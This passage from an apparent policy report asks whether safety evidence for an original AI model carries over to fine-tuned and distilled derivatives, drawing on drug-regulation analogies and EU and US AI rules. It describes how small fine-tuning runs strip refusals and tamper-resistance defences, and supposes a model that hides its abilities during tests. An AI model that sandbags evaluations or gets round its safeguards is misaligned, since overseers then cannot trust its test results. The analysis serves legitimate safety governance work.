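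A weaker filter may achieve very little. OpenAI filtered hazardous material from gpt-oss's pre-training data and roughly halved the data it used from several other biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, which hadn't had the same reduction, and found no sign that gpt-oss was worse at biology than its general ability would predict. B therefore needs to know how thoroughly A filtered and whether A tested the effect, not just that A "filtered harmful content".

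#### Can pre-training protect behaviour as well?

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works for precise knowledge that appears in few documents, but not for propensities. Being rude or complying with a harmful request doesn't require rare facts. They tested models that another team had trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful content, and found that the models did not consistently resist fine-tuning attacks better than unfiltered ones.

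SafeLM, which comes from the same project, nevertheless kept its refusals when Shang and colleagues fine-tuned it on school mathematics. These results are compatible because fine-tuning on mathematics is much milder than a deliberate attack. The rewritten pages and added refusals in SafeLM's training data may also teach behaviour that deleting data can't. However, SafeLM averaged 27.4% on tests of general knowledge, common sense and mathematics, compared with 48.2% for the student model of the same size that learned safety from it. A developer that wants B to build on its model may be unwilling to accept this lower capability.

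### Training a model to resist tampering

Retraining a large model from scratch is expensive, so researchers have also tried to add resistance to models that are already trained. One method, circuit breaking, trains the model so that its internal activity becomes scrambled when it processes a harmful topic and stays the same otherwise. Another, latent adversarial training, disturbs the internal activity to bring out bad behaviour and trains the model to behave well anyway.

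These methods work well against people who can only send the model text, but much less well against people who can change its weights. According to O'Brien and colleagues, several hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer can consistently undo the existing techniques. They cite earlier tests of TAR, a method designed specifically to resist tampering, in which it withstood fine-tuning poorly and made models less fluent.

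Harmless fine-tuning can remove a model's protection. In the experiment with Wikipedia text, circuit breaking rapidly lost its effect, with or without latent adversarial training. B might therefore remove A's protection simply by teaching the model medicine. A likely reason is that training after pre-training changes how a model uses its knowledge without erasing much of it, so further training can bring it back.

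The methods can still be useful alongside filtering. Circuit breaking made it harder for the filtered models to use dangerous passages, and the combination resisted some attacks better than either defence alone. But Tse and colleagues say current safeguards typically fail across the full range of changes, which includes pruning, merging and quantisation as well as fine-tuning. If A claims that A1 is tamper-resistant, B should ask which changes A tested and how long each one lasted.

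### Certifying a region of safe changes

Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, try to prove in advance that a whole set of changes is safe. The method works as follows:

- A chooses a measure of performance and the worst result it will accept.
- An algorithm gives each weight a range around its present value. It then calculates a limit on the worst result that any combination of weights within those ranges could produce.
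- The algorithm widens the ranges as far as it can while that limit remains acceptable.
- B trains the model on any data and by any method. Whenever a weight leaves its range, B moves it back to the nearest edge.

For example, if a weight of 0.50 is allowed to vary between 0.48 and 0.53, and B's training would move it to 0.57, B sets it to 0.53.

Suppose A could do this for the attack success rate *h* and certify that

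*h*(M) ≤ *h*(A1) + *δ*

for every model M in the region. If B's assistant were in the region, B would have exactly the result it needs, *h*(B) − *h*(A1) ≤ *δ*, without running a single safety test. B could prove its compliance by showing that every weight was within its range. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues suggest that publishers could use such guarantees in their terms of use.

The certificate still depends on a sample of test questions. For a measure between 0 and 1, A has to leave an allowance of

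√(ln(1/*β*) / (2*N*)),

where *N* is the number of test questions and *β* is the accepted chance that the certificate is wrong. With 1,000 questions and *β* at 5%, the allowance is 3.9 percentage points. If A1's measured rate is 4% and the limit is 6%, the worst measured rate in the region could be no more than 2.1%, so even A1 itself would fail. With about 15,000 questions, the allowance falls to one point and A can start to certify some changes. Those questions must also represent the requests that B's users will make.

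#### What the researchers have certified so far

The largest obstacle is size. The researchers certified changes to a small network for recognising handwritten digits and to the final part of an image classifier. They also used frozen large language models from several companies to turn text into numbers, but certified changes only to a single layer that sorted those numbers into categories such as hateful and harmless. Each certificate covered accuracy on an earlier task, not a chatbot's refusals or honesty.

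The calculated limits become looser as networks get deeper. In a deep network, the early layers may have almost no room to change, but B may need to change them to teach the model medicine.

A safe region can also prevent a model from learning a new task well. In one test with handwritten digits, a model confined to its region reached only 20% accuracy on the next pair of digits. When the researchers used some data from that next task to choose which weights to leave free, accuracy rose to 73%. A would therefore probably need to know something about B's plans before publishing the region. The region also restrains only developers who agree to stay inside it.

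### Do any of these methods cover distilled students?

C's model doesn't contain A's weights, so a certified region around those weights doesn't apply to it. A's filtering also doesn't affect C's pre-training data.

A worst-case study of A2 would give C a little more evidence. If even the versions of A2 trained for misuse can't explain a dangerous procedure correctly, A2's ordinary answers are unlikely to teach it in full. But the study would cover only what C's model could learn from A2, not what it already knows from its own pre-training.

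A could investigate this by collecting answers from A2 as a customer would, training several publicly available base models on them, and measuring each model's dangerous skills before and after. Tse and colleagues include distillation among the changes that worst-case analysis should cover, but Wallace and colleagues tested only modified versions of gpt-oss, not students distilled from it. Even a thorough study would cover only the base models A tried, and C might use a stronger one released later.

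## How do drug and device regulators treat a maker's own changes and another maker's copy?

Medicines regulators have dealt with a similar problem for decades. A company that changes how it makes its own medicine can usually still rely on its earlier clinical trials if laboratory tests show that the product has hardly changed. A company that copies another company's medicine has to provide more evidence, although regulators in Europe and North America have recently narrowed the difference.

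The clearest example is biological medicines, such as insulin and antibodies, which living cells produce. Their molecules are large, and each batch contains a mixture of slightly different versions. A small change in how the cells grow can alter that mixture, so regulators ask whether the differences between two biological medicines matter to patients, rather than expecting the medicines to be identical.

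### When a maker changes its own process

Makers often change their manufacturing processes, for example to produce more or to extend a product's shelf life. Regulators and drug companies agreed on an international guideline for such changes, ICH Q5E. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) published it as *Comparability of Biotechnological/Biological Products* (2005), and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published the same text as *Q5E Comparability of Biotechnological/Biological Products Subject to Changes in Their Manufacturing Process* (2005).

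Q5E covers proteins that laboratories can purify and analyse well, and changes made both during development and after approval. It applies only when a single manufacturer makes the change and can directly compare the old product with the new one. A contractor working for the licence holder counts as part of the same manufacturer, so access to samples and results seems to matter, rather than who owns the factory. If A hired B to fine-tune A1 and gave B its test records, the two would be closer to Q5E's single manufacturer than if B worked independently.

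To pass, the old and new products must be "highly similar". The maker must also know enough about the product to predict that any remaining differences won't make it less safe or effective. The second condition can be harder to meet. A laboratory may find that the sugars attached to an antibody have changed slightly, but that finding helps only if somebody knows what those sugars do in the body.

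The maker begins with laboratory tests and goes on to studies in animals or people only if the tests leave a relevant doubt:

| Result of the laboratory comparison | What follows |
|---|---|
| Highly similar, with no harm foreseen | The products are comparable |
| Highly similar, but the tests may be too weak to find differences that matter | The maker considers better tests, or studies in animals or people |
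| Some differences, which the maker's experience and data show to be harmless | The products are comparable |
| Some differences that might do harm | The maker considers studies in animals or people, because more laboratory data probably won't help |
| Large differences | The products are not comparable, and Q5E no longer applies |

The second row avoids the fault in the "no detected harm" rule for model updates. The third row favours the original maker, because a newcomer has less experience to draw on when justifying a difference.

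Routine batch checks are generally not enough to assess a change, because makers choose them to confirm ordinary quality. If a new ingredient could introduce a new impurity, the maker may need a new test for it. OpenAI had a similar gap when it added a new reward to GPT-4o's training without a release test for flattery.

EMA also tells makers to check whether a series of changes has caused the product to drift. It suggests an analysis of the material from the main clinical trials could be a useful reference point. A1 could serve the same purpose for A's updates.

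If a change significantly improves a product's safety or efficacy, regulators may accept the new product, but it may no longer count as comparable to the old one. Developers usually intend a new AI model to be noticeably more capable than the last, so by this reasoning many model updates wouldn't qualify for a comparability argument.

### What another company has to show

A biosimilar is another company's close copy of a biological medicine. According to a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, *FDA Moves to Streamline Approach to Biosimilars* (2025), US law requires a biosimilar to be highly similar to the original, apart from minor differences in clinically inactive components, and to have no clinically meaningful differences from it in safety, purity or potency.

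Q5E also uses the phrase "highly similar", but the copier begins with much less information. It doesn't have the original maker's cells, growing conditions, purification steps or development records, so it has to obtain the finished medicine, analyse it and design its own process to make the same molecule.

EMA's *Reflection paper on a tailored clinical approach in biosimilar development* (2026) describes the usual comparison. The copier measures a property, such as potency, in many batches of the original and calculates a range:

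mean ± *x* × standard deviation.

The copier has to justify its choice of *x*, which is generally smaller for properties that matter more. If the original's potency averages 100 units with a standard deviation of 3, and *x* is 2, every batch of the copy should fall between 94 and 106. The reasoning is that patients already receive batches of the original that vary this much, so a copy within the range should work equally well.

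EMA generally wants at least 10 batches of the original, says 15 to 30 are often best, and usually expects at least six batches of the copy. The copy's maker should write the plan in advance, including what it will do if an important property falls outside the range, so that a bad result is harder to explain away afterwards.

Copiers also have to measure the original's protein content instead of trusting the label. The EMA has seen several copies fail to match the original in people because of a difference in protein content that was found only later. B should retest A1's weights for much the same reason.

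After the laboratory work, the copy's maker runs a pharmacokinetic study, which measures how much of the medicine enters people's blood and how long it stays there. The maker also checks for unwanted immune reactions. Until recently, regulators typically also expected a comparative efficacy trial, which compares how well some patients do on the original with how well others do on the copy.

### Should a copier have to prove more?

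Scientists at Amgen, a maker of original biological medicines, argued in 2012 that a biosimilar's maker needs to go beyond a simple comparability exercise because it lacks information the original maker has. They called this the "knowledge gap". Amgen paid for the work and would benefit if copies were harder to approve. The argument still has some merit, because a company with years of development records is better placed to judge whether an unexpected difference is harmless.

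EMA takes the opposite view, saying that a protein's structure determines what it does in the body, so two proteins with the same structure will have the same effect, whoever makes them. Since the 1990s, makers have replaced the stock of cells from which they grow a product, or even changed the type of production system, without a new efficacy trial. EMA considers such changes scientifically comparable to developing a biosimilar.

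EMA's argument seems stronger where scientists can measure the finished molecule well, because a patient's body responds to the molecule and not to the original maker's files. But those files can still help a copier decide what to measure. EMA can do without them only because public knowledge and sensitive laboratory methods now supply most of the information the copier lacks.

#### How the rules changed in 2025 and 2026

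In October 2025, the FDA published draft guidance, *Scientific Considerations in Demonstrating Biosimilarity to a Reference Product*, under which it would no longer routinely ask for efficacy trials for biosimilar therapeutic proteins. The FDA says these trials take one to three years, cost $24 million on average and are generally less sensitive than many laboratory tests.

Suppose, for example, that 60% of patients respond to the original and 59% to a slightly weaker copy. A trial with 300 patients in each group would almost certainly miss this one-point difference, because the standard error of the difference would be about four percentage points. A good potency test might detect the copy's lower potency in an afternoon.

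Latham & Watkins list the conditions under which the FDA suggests doing without the trial:

- Both products come from cloned cell lines, are highly pure and are easy to characterise in the laboratory.
- Scientists generally understand how the original's measurable properties affect its efficacy, and the comparison can test those properties.
- A pharmacokinetic study in people is feasible and clinically relevant.

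A medicine that acts only where a doctor applies it may still need a clinical trial, because measuring it in the blood would reveal little.

EMA adopted a similar position in March 2026, after finding that past efficacy trials generally added no decisive evidence. It received 400 comments on its proposal, and its *Outcome of the Public Consultation* (2026) reports broad support and requests for clearer criteria. Health Canada followed in May, according to Mondaq's *Health Canada Finalizes Biosimilar Guidance*.

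In March 2026, the FDA also proposed to ease its requirements for pharmacokinetic studies. It would let some makers of copies compare their product with a version of the original approved abroad. The agency also withdrew its general guidance from 2015, issued when it had approved only one biosimilar. It presented both reforms partly as ways to lower drug prices, so its motives were not purely scientific. But the EMA and Health Canada reached much the same conclusion about efficacy trials.

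| Evidence | Maker's own change | Copy, under the older approach | Copy, under the newer approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory comparison | Yes, with the maker's own samples and records | Yes, with samples of the finished original | Yes, with samples of the finished original |
| Pharmacokinetic study in people | Only if laboratory results leave a doubt | Yes | Yes, in most cases |
| Efficacy trial | Only if a doubt remains | Usually | Only in exceptional cases |

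The maker of a copy also gets the lighter standard when it later changes its own product. Legal 500's *FDA Finalizes Q&A Guidance On Postapproval Manufacturing Changes* (2026) reports that the FDA intends its October 2026 guidance on changes to licensed biosimilars to be consistent with Q5E. By the same logic, once B has properly tested its first medical assistant, it could use that assistant as the reference model for its own updates. It would then have the training data and test records it lacked when it began with A1.

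### Medical devices and chains of comparison

US device law lets a company rely more directly on another maker's product. Under the 510(k) procedure, a maker can bring a device to market by showing that it is "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on sale, called the predicate, which may be a competitor's.

The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. If its technology differs, the maker must show that the difference raises no new kinds of safety or effectiveness questions and that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate. Many devices pass without a clinical trial.

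B might find this attractive, but it would have trouble meeting the first requirement, because an assistant for doctors doesn't have the same intended use as a general-purpose model.

The best-known criticism of 510(k) is that small differences can add up over a long chain of comparisons, so that the last device differs a great deal from the first. A predicate may have reached the market by comparison with an earlier device, which relied on another before it. Some chains go back to devices that were already on sale in 1976, when the current system began, and that the FDA had never reviewed in the modern sense.

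DePuy recalled its ASR XL artificial hip in 2010 after too many patients had needed another operation. In 2013, Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced the hip's ancestry through 95 devices and more than five decades. A maker may also cite several earlier devices as predicates for one new device, which can then combine features that nobody has tested together. Merged AI models have a similar problem, because tests of the two parent models don't cover the merged one.

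The US Institute of Medicine, an independent advisory body, recommended in 2011 that the FDA replace 510(k). It concluded that the procedure generally could not show a device was safe and effective, because equivalence to a predicate is weak evidence if nobody assessed the predicate. Defenders of 510(k) reply that most devices cleared this way have caused no serious problems, and that full trials for every modest improvement would be slow and expensive. The FDA can ask for clinical data when it sees a reason to.

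Q5E notes that drift can happen even when one company makes all the changes. It is harder to notice when a different company makes each change, because nobody may have the full history. The chain from Alibaba's Qwen through DeepSeek to Zyphra's ZR1-1.5B already involves three developers.

#### Plans for a maker's own AI updates

A separate FDA arrangement lets a maker that expects to update its own AI device submit a predetermined change control plan for review along with the device. BioWorld reported in December 2024 that the FDA had finalised its guidance on these plans.

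A plan describes the changes the maker intends to make, how it will make and test them, and their possible benefits and risks. For example, the maker of software that finds signs of stroke in brain scans might plan to retrain it on images from a new type of scanner. The plan would specify the test data and the lowest acceptable detection rate. If the retrained software passes, the maker can release it without a new application. A change outside the plan may need a new review.

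The law also allows only the version that the FDA reviewed, before any changes under the plan, to serve as a predicate. If A1 were the reviewed version of a device and A2 an update made under the plan, A could release A2, but B could compare its product only with A1.

The FDA has proposed something similar for treatments that edit a patient's genes. An applicant would define limits on how a product may vary and support them with clinical data and laboratory criteria (Akin, *FDA Focuses On Individualized Gene Therapy Development*, 2026). The applicant could then usually add variants within those limits on laboratory evidence alone. If the laboratory results don't reliably predict what happens in patients, the FDA would still expect clinical data.

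This resembles the certified region of safe weights that Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues proposed. But the FDA's proposal depends on knowing how a laboratory measurement relates to harm in patients, and AI researchers rarely know how a model's weights relate to harm.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

B starts closer to its original than any biosimilar maker does, because the weights it downloads are identical to A1's, but it then changes them on purpose. EMA expects a biosimilar maker to adjust its process if its product differs from the original in an important way, and it won't accept clinical data to justify substantial differences. B can't remove all its differences from A1 without giving up the medical assistant it set out to make.

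B is therefore more like a company that deliberately alters an approved antibody to treat another disease. That company couldn't use the biosimilar route for the new antibody. Some knowledge about the original would still be useful, but the company would need its own evidence that the altered product is safe and effective.

C is more like a biosimilar's maker, since it works from a finished product without the original's development records. But a biosimilar's maker can take the original's molecules apart and measure them, while C sees only A2's answers. C's base model also shapes the resulting model.

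#### No agreed list of things to measure

The biggest difference is that scientists often know which properties of a protein matter, but nobody has an agreed list of measurable attributes that predict whether a model will do harm. Proteins with the same structure should act the same way, but models with similar internals may behave differently, as happened with the programming model Sushi-Coder.

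Regulators dropped most efficacy trials for biosimilars because laboratory measurements detect differences better than trials do. For AI models, the closest equivalent would be examining the weights or internal activity, which is still a poor substitute for testing what the model does. The reasoning behind the biosimilar reforms therefore supports requiring behavioural tests from B, although their conclusion alone might suggest that B could skip them.

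The EMA won't waive an efficacy trial if nobody understands how a medicine works or if the available laboratory methods aren't sensitive enough. It cites many cell-based medicines as examples of products still too poorly understood. Large language models would belong in the same group.

Capability claims come closest to the biosimilar case, because testers can at least define the dangerous skill. For a propensity claim, it is much less clear what to measure, and a model that behaves well in the test may behave differently elsewhere.

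#### No natural range of acceptable variation

Even with an agreed list, it would be hard to decide how much difference to allow. The range allowed for a biosimilar comes from the variation among batches of the original drug that patients already use. A1 is a single set of weights, so it has no batch variation from which to set a range.

A could repeat A1's post-training with several random seeds and use the spread in results as the acceptable range for B's assistant. But people would have used only one of the resulting models, so the others would have no record of safe use. The range would also be widest for the least stable originals. If the attack success rate varied from 2% to 12% across seeds, B's assistant could comply with 11% of harmful requests and still be within range, although A1 complied with 4%.

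#### A baseline that nobody has licensed

The original medicine that a biosimilar copies has passed a full regulatory review. Health Canada, for example, accepts a medicine as a reference only if it had comprehensive quality, laboratory and clinical data when it was first approved and has built up a substantial record since then, according to Mondaq.

A1 may have had no such review. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has a test for a "similarly safe or safer" model, but in most places A decides what to test and when A1 is safe enough. A derivative's resemblance to A1 is therefore only as reassuring as A's judgment that A1 is safe.

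Some users also attack models, which patients don't do to their medicines, and may try thousands of wordings until one gets past a model's refusals. Two models could each refuse 96% of the same test requests but fail on different ones, so matching averages would give B little protection against an attacker who needs only one answer.

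## What do AI laws and codes allow a derivative's developer to rely on?

In the EU, A remains responsible for its model no matter how much A changes it, and has to keep its safety assessment current. B usually takes on no duties as a model developer because its changes to A1 are too small, so it seldom has to show a regulator that A's evidence covers B's assistant. The issue arises mainly under a voluntary EU code, which relaxes some requirements for a model that is about as safe as one its developer can already vouch for.

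### Which changes make a new model?

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, which is roughly the company that develops it and puts it on the market under its own name. Providers must document the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act classes the most advanced models as having systemic risk, and their providers must also assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

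The Act doesn't specify when a changed model becomes a new one. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run and includes everything the same provider later does to the model. The law firm Orrick states in *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) that the original provider's later work never creates a new model.

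A1 and A2 are therefore one model in law. A doesn't have to start its paperwork again for A2, but it must keep the documents up to date and, if the model has systemic risk, keep assessing that risk. The lifecycle rule determines who is responsible, but it doesn't imply that A2 is as safe as A1.

The Commission names distillation, quantisation and merging among the techniques that make it hard to decide whether the result is a new model. If A distils A2 into a smaller model, the law may treat the two as the same model, even though the smaller one may refuse far fewer harmful requests.

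Work that another company does on A's behalf counts as A's own, much as a contractor counts as part of the manufacturer under ICH Q5E. A might also count as the one that modified the model if B fine-tuned A1 through a service on A's servers and never received the weights, because A would still control them.

### One third of the original computation

A company that modifies another developer's model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission uses computation as a rough indicator, and a change is probably significant if it took more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

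Suppose that A1 has 70 billion weights and that A trained it on 15 trillion tokens. A common estimate is six operations per weight per token:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations.

A third of that is 2.1 × 10^24. If B fine-tunes all the weights on one billion tokens of medical text, it uses

6 × (70 × 10^9) × 10^9 = 4.2 × 10^20 operations,

which is 5,000 times below the threshold. B would need five trillion tokens to reach it.

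Fine-tuning can damage a model's safety with far less data. The table shows the compute needed to train a model of A1's size on the data from two earlier experiments: Wang and colleagues' 9,000 examples per task, and O'Brien and colleagues' text on biological threats. The calculation uses 500 tokens per example and one pass through the data.

| Training data | Tokens | Operations | Times below the threshold |
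|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 harmless examples | 4.5 million | 1.9 × 10^18 | About 1,100,000 |
| Text on biological threats | 300 million | 1.3 × 10^20 | About 17,000 |
| B's medical text | 1 billion | 4.2 × 10^20 | 5,000 |

If B doesn't know how much computation A used and can't estimate it, the limit is a third of a fixed threshold, which comes to 3.3 × 10^24 operations if the original model has systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 if it doesn't. A1 falls just short of the level for systemic risk, so B's limit would drop by a factor of 63, to the lower figure. B's computation would still be about one-eightieth of that limit.

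The Commission gives several reasons for the one-third threshold. A change that large probably involves a lot of new data and alters the model enough that regulators and customers need new documents. The original provider also can't reasonably foresee how it will affect systemic risk. A relative threshold treats models of different sizes alike, because the same data takes more computation on a larger model. The Commission accepts that few modifications reach the threshold today and describes it as mainly forward-looking.

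The one-third threshold is only an indicator, and the guidelines aren't binding. Somebody might turn A1 into a much better tool for cyberattacks with computation far below that threshold. This would meet the Commission's underlying test, a significant change in systemic risk, but it is unclear how the Commission would treat such a case.

Small changes can also add up. If five developers in a row each add 30% of the original model's training computation, the last model has had 2.5 times as much computation as the original, but none of the five has crossed the threshold. The guidelines have no rule for adding the changes together.

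If B did cross the threshold, it would have to document only its own modification and could rely on A's documents for the rest. But this reliance would be limited to documentation. If A1 had systemic risk, B's model would be presumed to have it too, and B would have to notify the Commission and take on the duties to assess and reduce that risk.

These rules may have changed. *EU AI Act News* (2026), from the law firm Mayer Brown, dates the guidelines to 28 April 2026 in one place and 18 July 2026 in another. The few details it gives match the text of 18 July 2025. In May 2026, the web page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) still listed only that text. B should check for a later version before relying on the numbers.

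#### Distillation

C doesn't modify A's weights, so the one-third threshold doesn't seem to apply to it. C is the provider of its own model if that model is general-purpose. The Commission's indicator of a general-purpose model is that it was trained with more than 10^23 operations and can generate language, or images or video from text. If C's model has 8 billion weights and C trained it on 10 trillion tokens, the training took 4.8 × 10^23 operations, so C has the ordinary duties of documentation and copyright, regardless of what it learned from A2.

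The computation C has to count for its model is about a twentieth of the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk. C doesn't have to count the computation that trained A2, but it does have to count what A2 used to write the answers, including answers that C threw away, unless the answers are publicly available. That adds very little. Writing a token takes about two operations per weight, so 100,000 answers of 2,000 tokens each from a model with 70 billion weights take about 2.8 × 10^19 operations.

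A student model can therefore acquire abilities from a teacher model that has systemic risk without coming under the same safety duties. The Commission can still designate C's model as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, but someone must first notice that equivalence.

### The Code's test for similar models

Providers can use the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), independent experts prepared the code, and signing it is voluntary. The signatories include Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The Commission's list, which can lag behind new signatures, doesn't include Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta or Moonshot AI, all of which have published the weights of widely used models.

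The Code's safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. A1, at the size given above, falls below that level, and B wouldn't count as a provider anyway. But the chapter has a detailed test of when one model is safe enough to compare with another. To apply that test to B and C, we assume from here on that all the models have systemic risk and that all three developers have signed the Code.

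The chapter is the work of Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Under its Appendix 2, a developer first has to establish that the model it wants to compare with is a "safe reference model" for a particular risk, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. The reference has to meet three conditions:

- It was on the market before the chapter was published in July 2025, or its developer has completed the full risk assessment, found the risks acceptable and reported to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.
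- The developer making the comparison has "sufficient visibility" into the reference's design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards.
- Nobody has other reasonable grounds to think that the reference's risks are unacceptable.

An old model can meet the first condition without having gone through the Code's assessment, much like the American predicates already on sale in 1976. The third condition gives some protection, but only against known problems.

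#### Who can see enough of the reference model?

The visibility condition matters most for B. The Code assumes that developers have sufficient visibility into models they made themselves. For another company's model, it assumes this only if the developer has all the information needed for a full risk assessment, including the weights.

B has A1's weights, but a full assessment also requires signatories to describe how they trained the model and on what data, and to give evaluators relevant training data and past test results where appropriate. B would need A's cooperation to get this information. Without it, B could still argue that it knows enough about A1, but it would have to allow for the gaps with a wider safety margin.

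C doesn't have A2's weights, so it can't benefit from the assumption even if A shares its test reports. C would have to argue that it knows enough about A2 from using it, which is hard to argue for the model's design or hidden tendencies.

B also has to compare its assistant with the right version of A1. For this test, each version counts as a separate model, and the same weights with different safeguards are different versions, so an assessment of A's filtered service wouldn't be enough.

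#### Is the new model "similarly safe or safer"?

Once a developer has a safe reference model, its own model qualifies for a given risk under these conditions:

- The developer doesn't foresee any materially different way in which the harm could come about.
- The new model's scores on relevant lightweight benchmarks are all no higher than the reference's, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk.
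- There is no known difference between the models that could foreseeably increase the risk in a material way, and no other reasonable ground to think it has increased.

Here is how the three developers would probably fare:

| | A2 compared with A1 | B's assistant compared with A1 | C's model compared with A2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Assumed | Not assumed without A's records | Not assumed |
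| Ways of causing harm | A can judge from its records and from what its users do | Probably the same for cyberattacks, but medical training could add new ones in biology | Depends heavily on C's base model |
| Benchmark scores | Higher if A has improved the relevant skills | May rise in biology and fall in cybersecurity | Unknown until C tests |
| Known differences | A can list its own changes | Added medical knowledge, possibly weaker refusals, none of A's filters | Different weights, pre-training data and safeguards |

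A doesn't pass automatically, because an update that makes the model more capable can fail the benchmark condition. B's assistant might pass more easily than A2 on cybersecurity, because fine-tuning often weakens skills outside its subject. B could then rely on A1 for cyber risk but would have to do the full work for biological risk. Judging each risk separately is a strength of the test because it stops a good result in one area from hiding a bad one in another.

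Meeting the benchmark condition gives less assurance than it seems to when the test is small. Suppose A1 solves 20% of 400 hacking tasks and B's assistant solves 19%. B's score is one point lower, but the standard error of the difference is about 2.8 points. Under the stricter release rule discussed earlier, B must compare the margin with −1 + 1.645 × 2.8, or 3.6 points, so it would fail if the margin were two points. Samwald and colleagues require a sufficiently wide safety margin for measurement error and missing information, but they give no formula, so two developers could reach different conclusions from the same scores.

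The condition about known differences has a similar weakness, because a developer that investigates less will know of fewer differences. B can't claim ignorance about its model's refusals, because it already knows that fine-tuning often weakens them. Whether weaker refusals amount to a material increase in risk depends on how far A relied on refusals when it judged A1 acceptable.

#### What a developer gains by passing

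A similarly safe model needs no independent external evaluation, and its developer doesn't have to give outside evaluators free access after release or publish a summary of its safety report. If the model qualifies as similarly safe for every risk its developer has identified, the developer can also skip the update that developers of the most capable models otherwise send the AI Office at least every six months.

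The developer still has to do its own assessment, although it may reuse parts of earlier ones that remain appropriate. It also has to explain to the AI Office how the two models meet each condition. That explanation is useful, but the main requirement lifted is for outside checks. If the developer wrongly decides that its model is similar, the people most likely to discover the mistake won't check the model. This danger would be greater with B than with A, because B knows less about the reference model.

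A reference model can also lose its status. The developer that relied on it then has six months to find another suitable reference or complete the work it skipped. Suppose A discovers that A1 hides some of its abilities during tests. Appendix 2 doesn't require A to tell B, and even after B finds out, B's assistant could stay in clinics for months while B does the missing work. Other parts of the Code require developers to act when they find that a model's risks are unacceptable, but B may not have done the tests that would show this.

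#### The duties on A's own updates

Measure 7.6 requires a signatory to update its report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its reasons for accepting the risks no longer hold. Such grounds include a material change in the model's capabilities or tendencies after further training, access to new tools, and new kinds of use. If A makes such a change deliberately, it must complete the new assessment before releasing A2.

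So under the Code, A can start from its old evidence but may reuse only what is still appropriate. The Code's trigger for a new report is broader than Anthropic's capability-based trigger, since an update that made A1 more deceptive but no more capable could still require a new report.

A serious incident with a similar model is also a reason to update the report. If B's assistant were similar enough to A1, an accident in B's clinic could oblige A to look at A1 again. Evidence of harm from one developer's model can therefore count against another's without the formal comparison that a developer needs before relying on evidence of safety.

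#### The earlier idea of "safely derived models"

The third draft of the Code, from March 2025, allowed lighter treatment for "safely derived models", which had to descend from a model that their developer had already assessed. The final version doesn't require descent and lets a developer compare its model with any safe reference model that it knows well enough.

This is an improvement in one respect, because descent from another model is by itself poor evidence of safety. C could in principle use the final test too, although its model inherits no weights from A2.

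But the change also gives developers perhaps too much choice. A company with several qualifying models could compare a new model with whichever one scores highest on the dangerous skill, rather than with the one it came from. A test based on descent would at least have required the developer to name the parent model and explain how it had been changed.

### When purpose matters more than computation

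The AI Act has separate rules for AI systems with high-risk uses. A company that makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system becomes its new provider if the system remains high-risk. A company that gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose also becomes its new provider. A substantial modification is one that the original provider didn't plan for in its first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose.

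The think tank CERRE explains in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) that a change of provider can also affect the company that made the original system. Even companies outside high-risk areas may have to support those that build on their products. CERRE considers general-purpose AI particularly difficult because its intended purpose is harder to identify.

If B's assistant helps doctors diagnose patients and needs outside approval as a medical device, it will be a high-risk system. B then has to show that the assistant meets the requirements for such systems, even if B fine-tuned A1 on only a few thousand examples. A's tests could form part of B's file, but they wouldn't cover how the assistant performs on patients.

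The law is more lenient about B's later updates. If a system keeps learning after release, changes that its provider planned and assessed at the outset don't count as substantial modifications. The FDA's change control plans work in a similar way.

Mayer Brown reports that an EU law of July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2027 for high-risk uses, such as recruitment and policing, and to August 2028 for AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products. Systems already in service by those dates generally come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly. B could therefore launch an assistant in 2027 and stay outside these rules until it significantly changed the assistant's design, although the existing law on medical devices would still apply.

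### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models whose training took more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training and any later fine-tuning or other material modification. Training A1 in the worked example took about a sixteenth of that threshold, so suppose instead that A had used 2 × 10^26 operations.

A would have to publish a transparency report when it released a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The law doesn't define how much change is substantial, but developers with annual revenues above $500 million have to explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide this. These developers therefore largely decide for themselves which updates require a report, as Anthropic does in its policy.

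B seems to have no duties under SB 53 as a frontier developer, even though its assistant may contain the weights of a frontier model. The law defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, the required amount of computation, and B's fine-tuning uses far less. The law also doesn't cover C unless C used that much computation itself, because SB 53 has no special rule for distillation. SB 53 has no counterpart to the Code's similarity test either, so it gives B no official way to rely on A's results.

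As New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, the RAISE Act explicitly covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. However, it applied only to developers that had spent over $100 million in total on computing for frontier models, so a newcomer like C could have distilled a powerful model without being subject to the act.

New York has since amended the act to bring it closer to California's law, effective January 2027. C should go by the amended definitions, since the 2025 clause on distillation isn't a reliable guide to its duties.

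### Who has to test a derivative below the thresholds?

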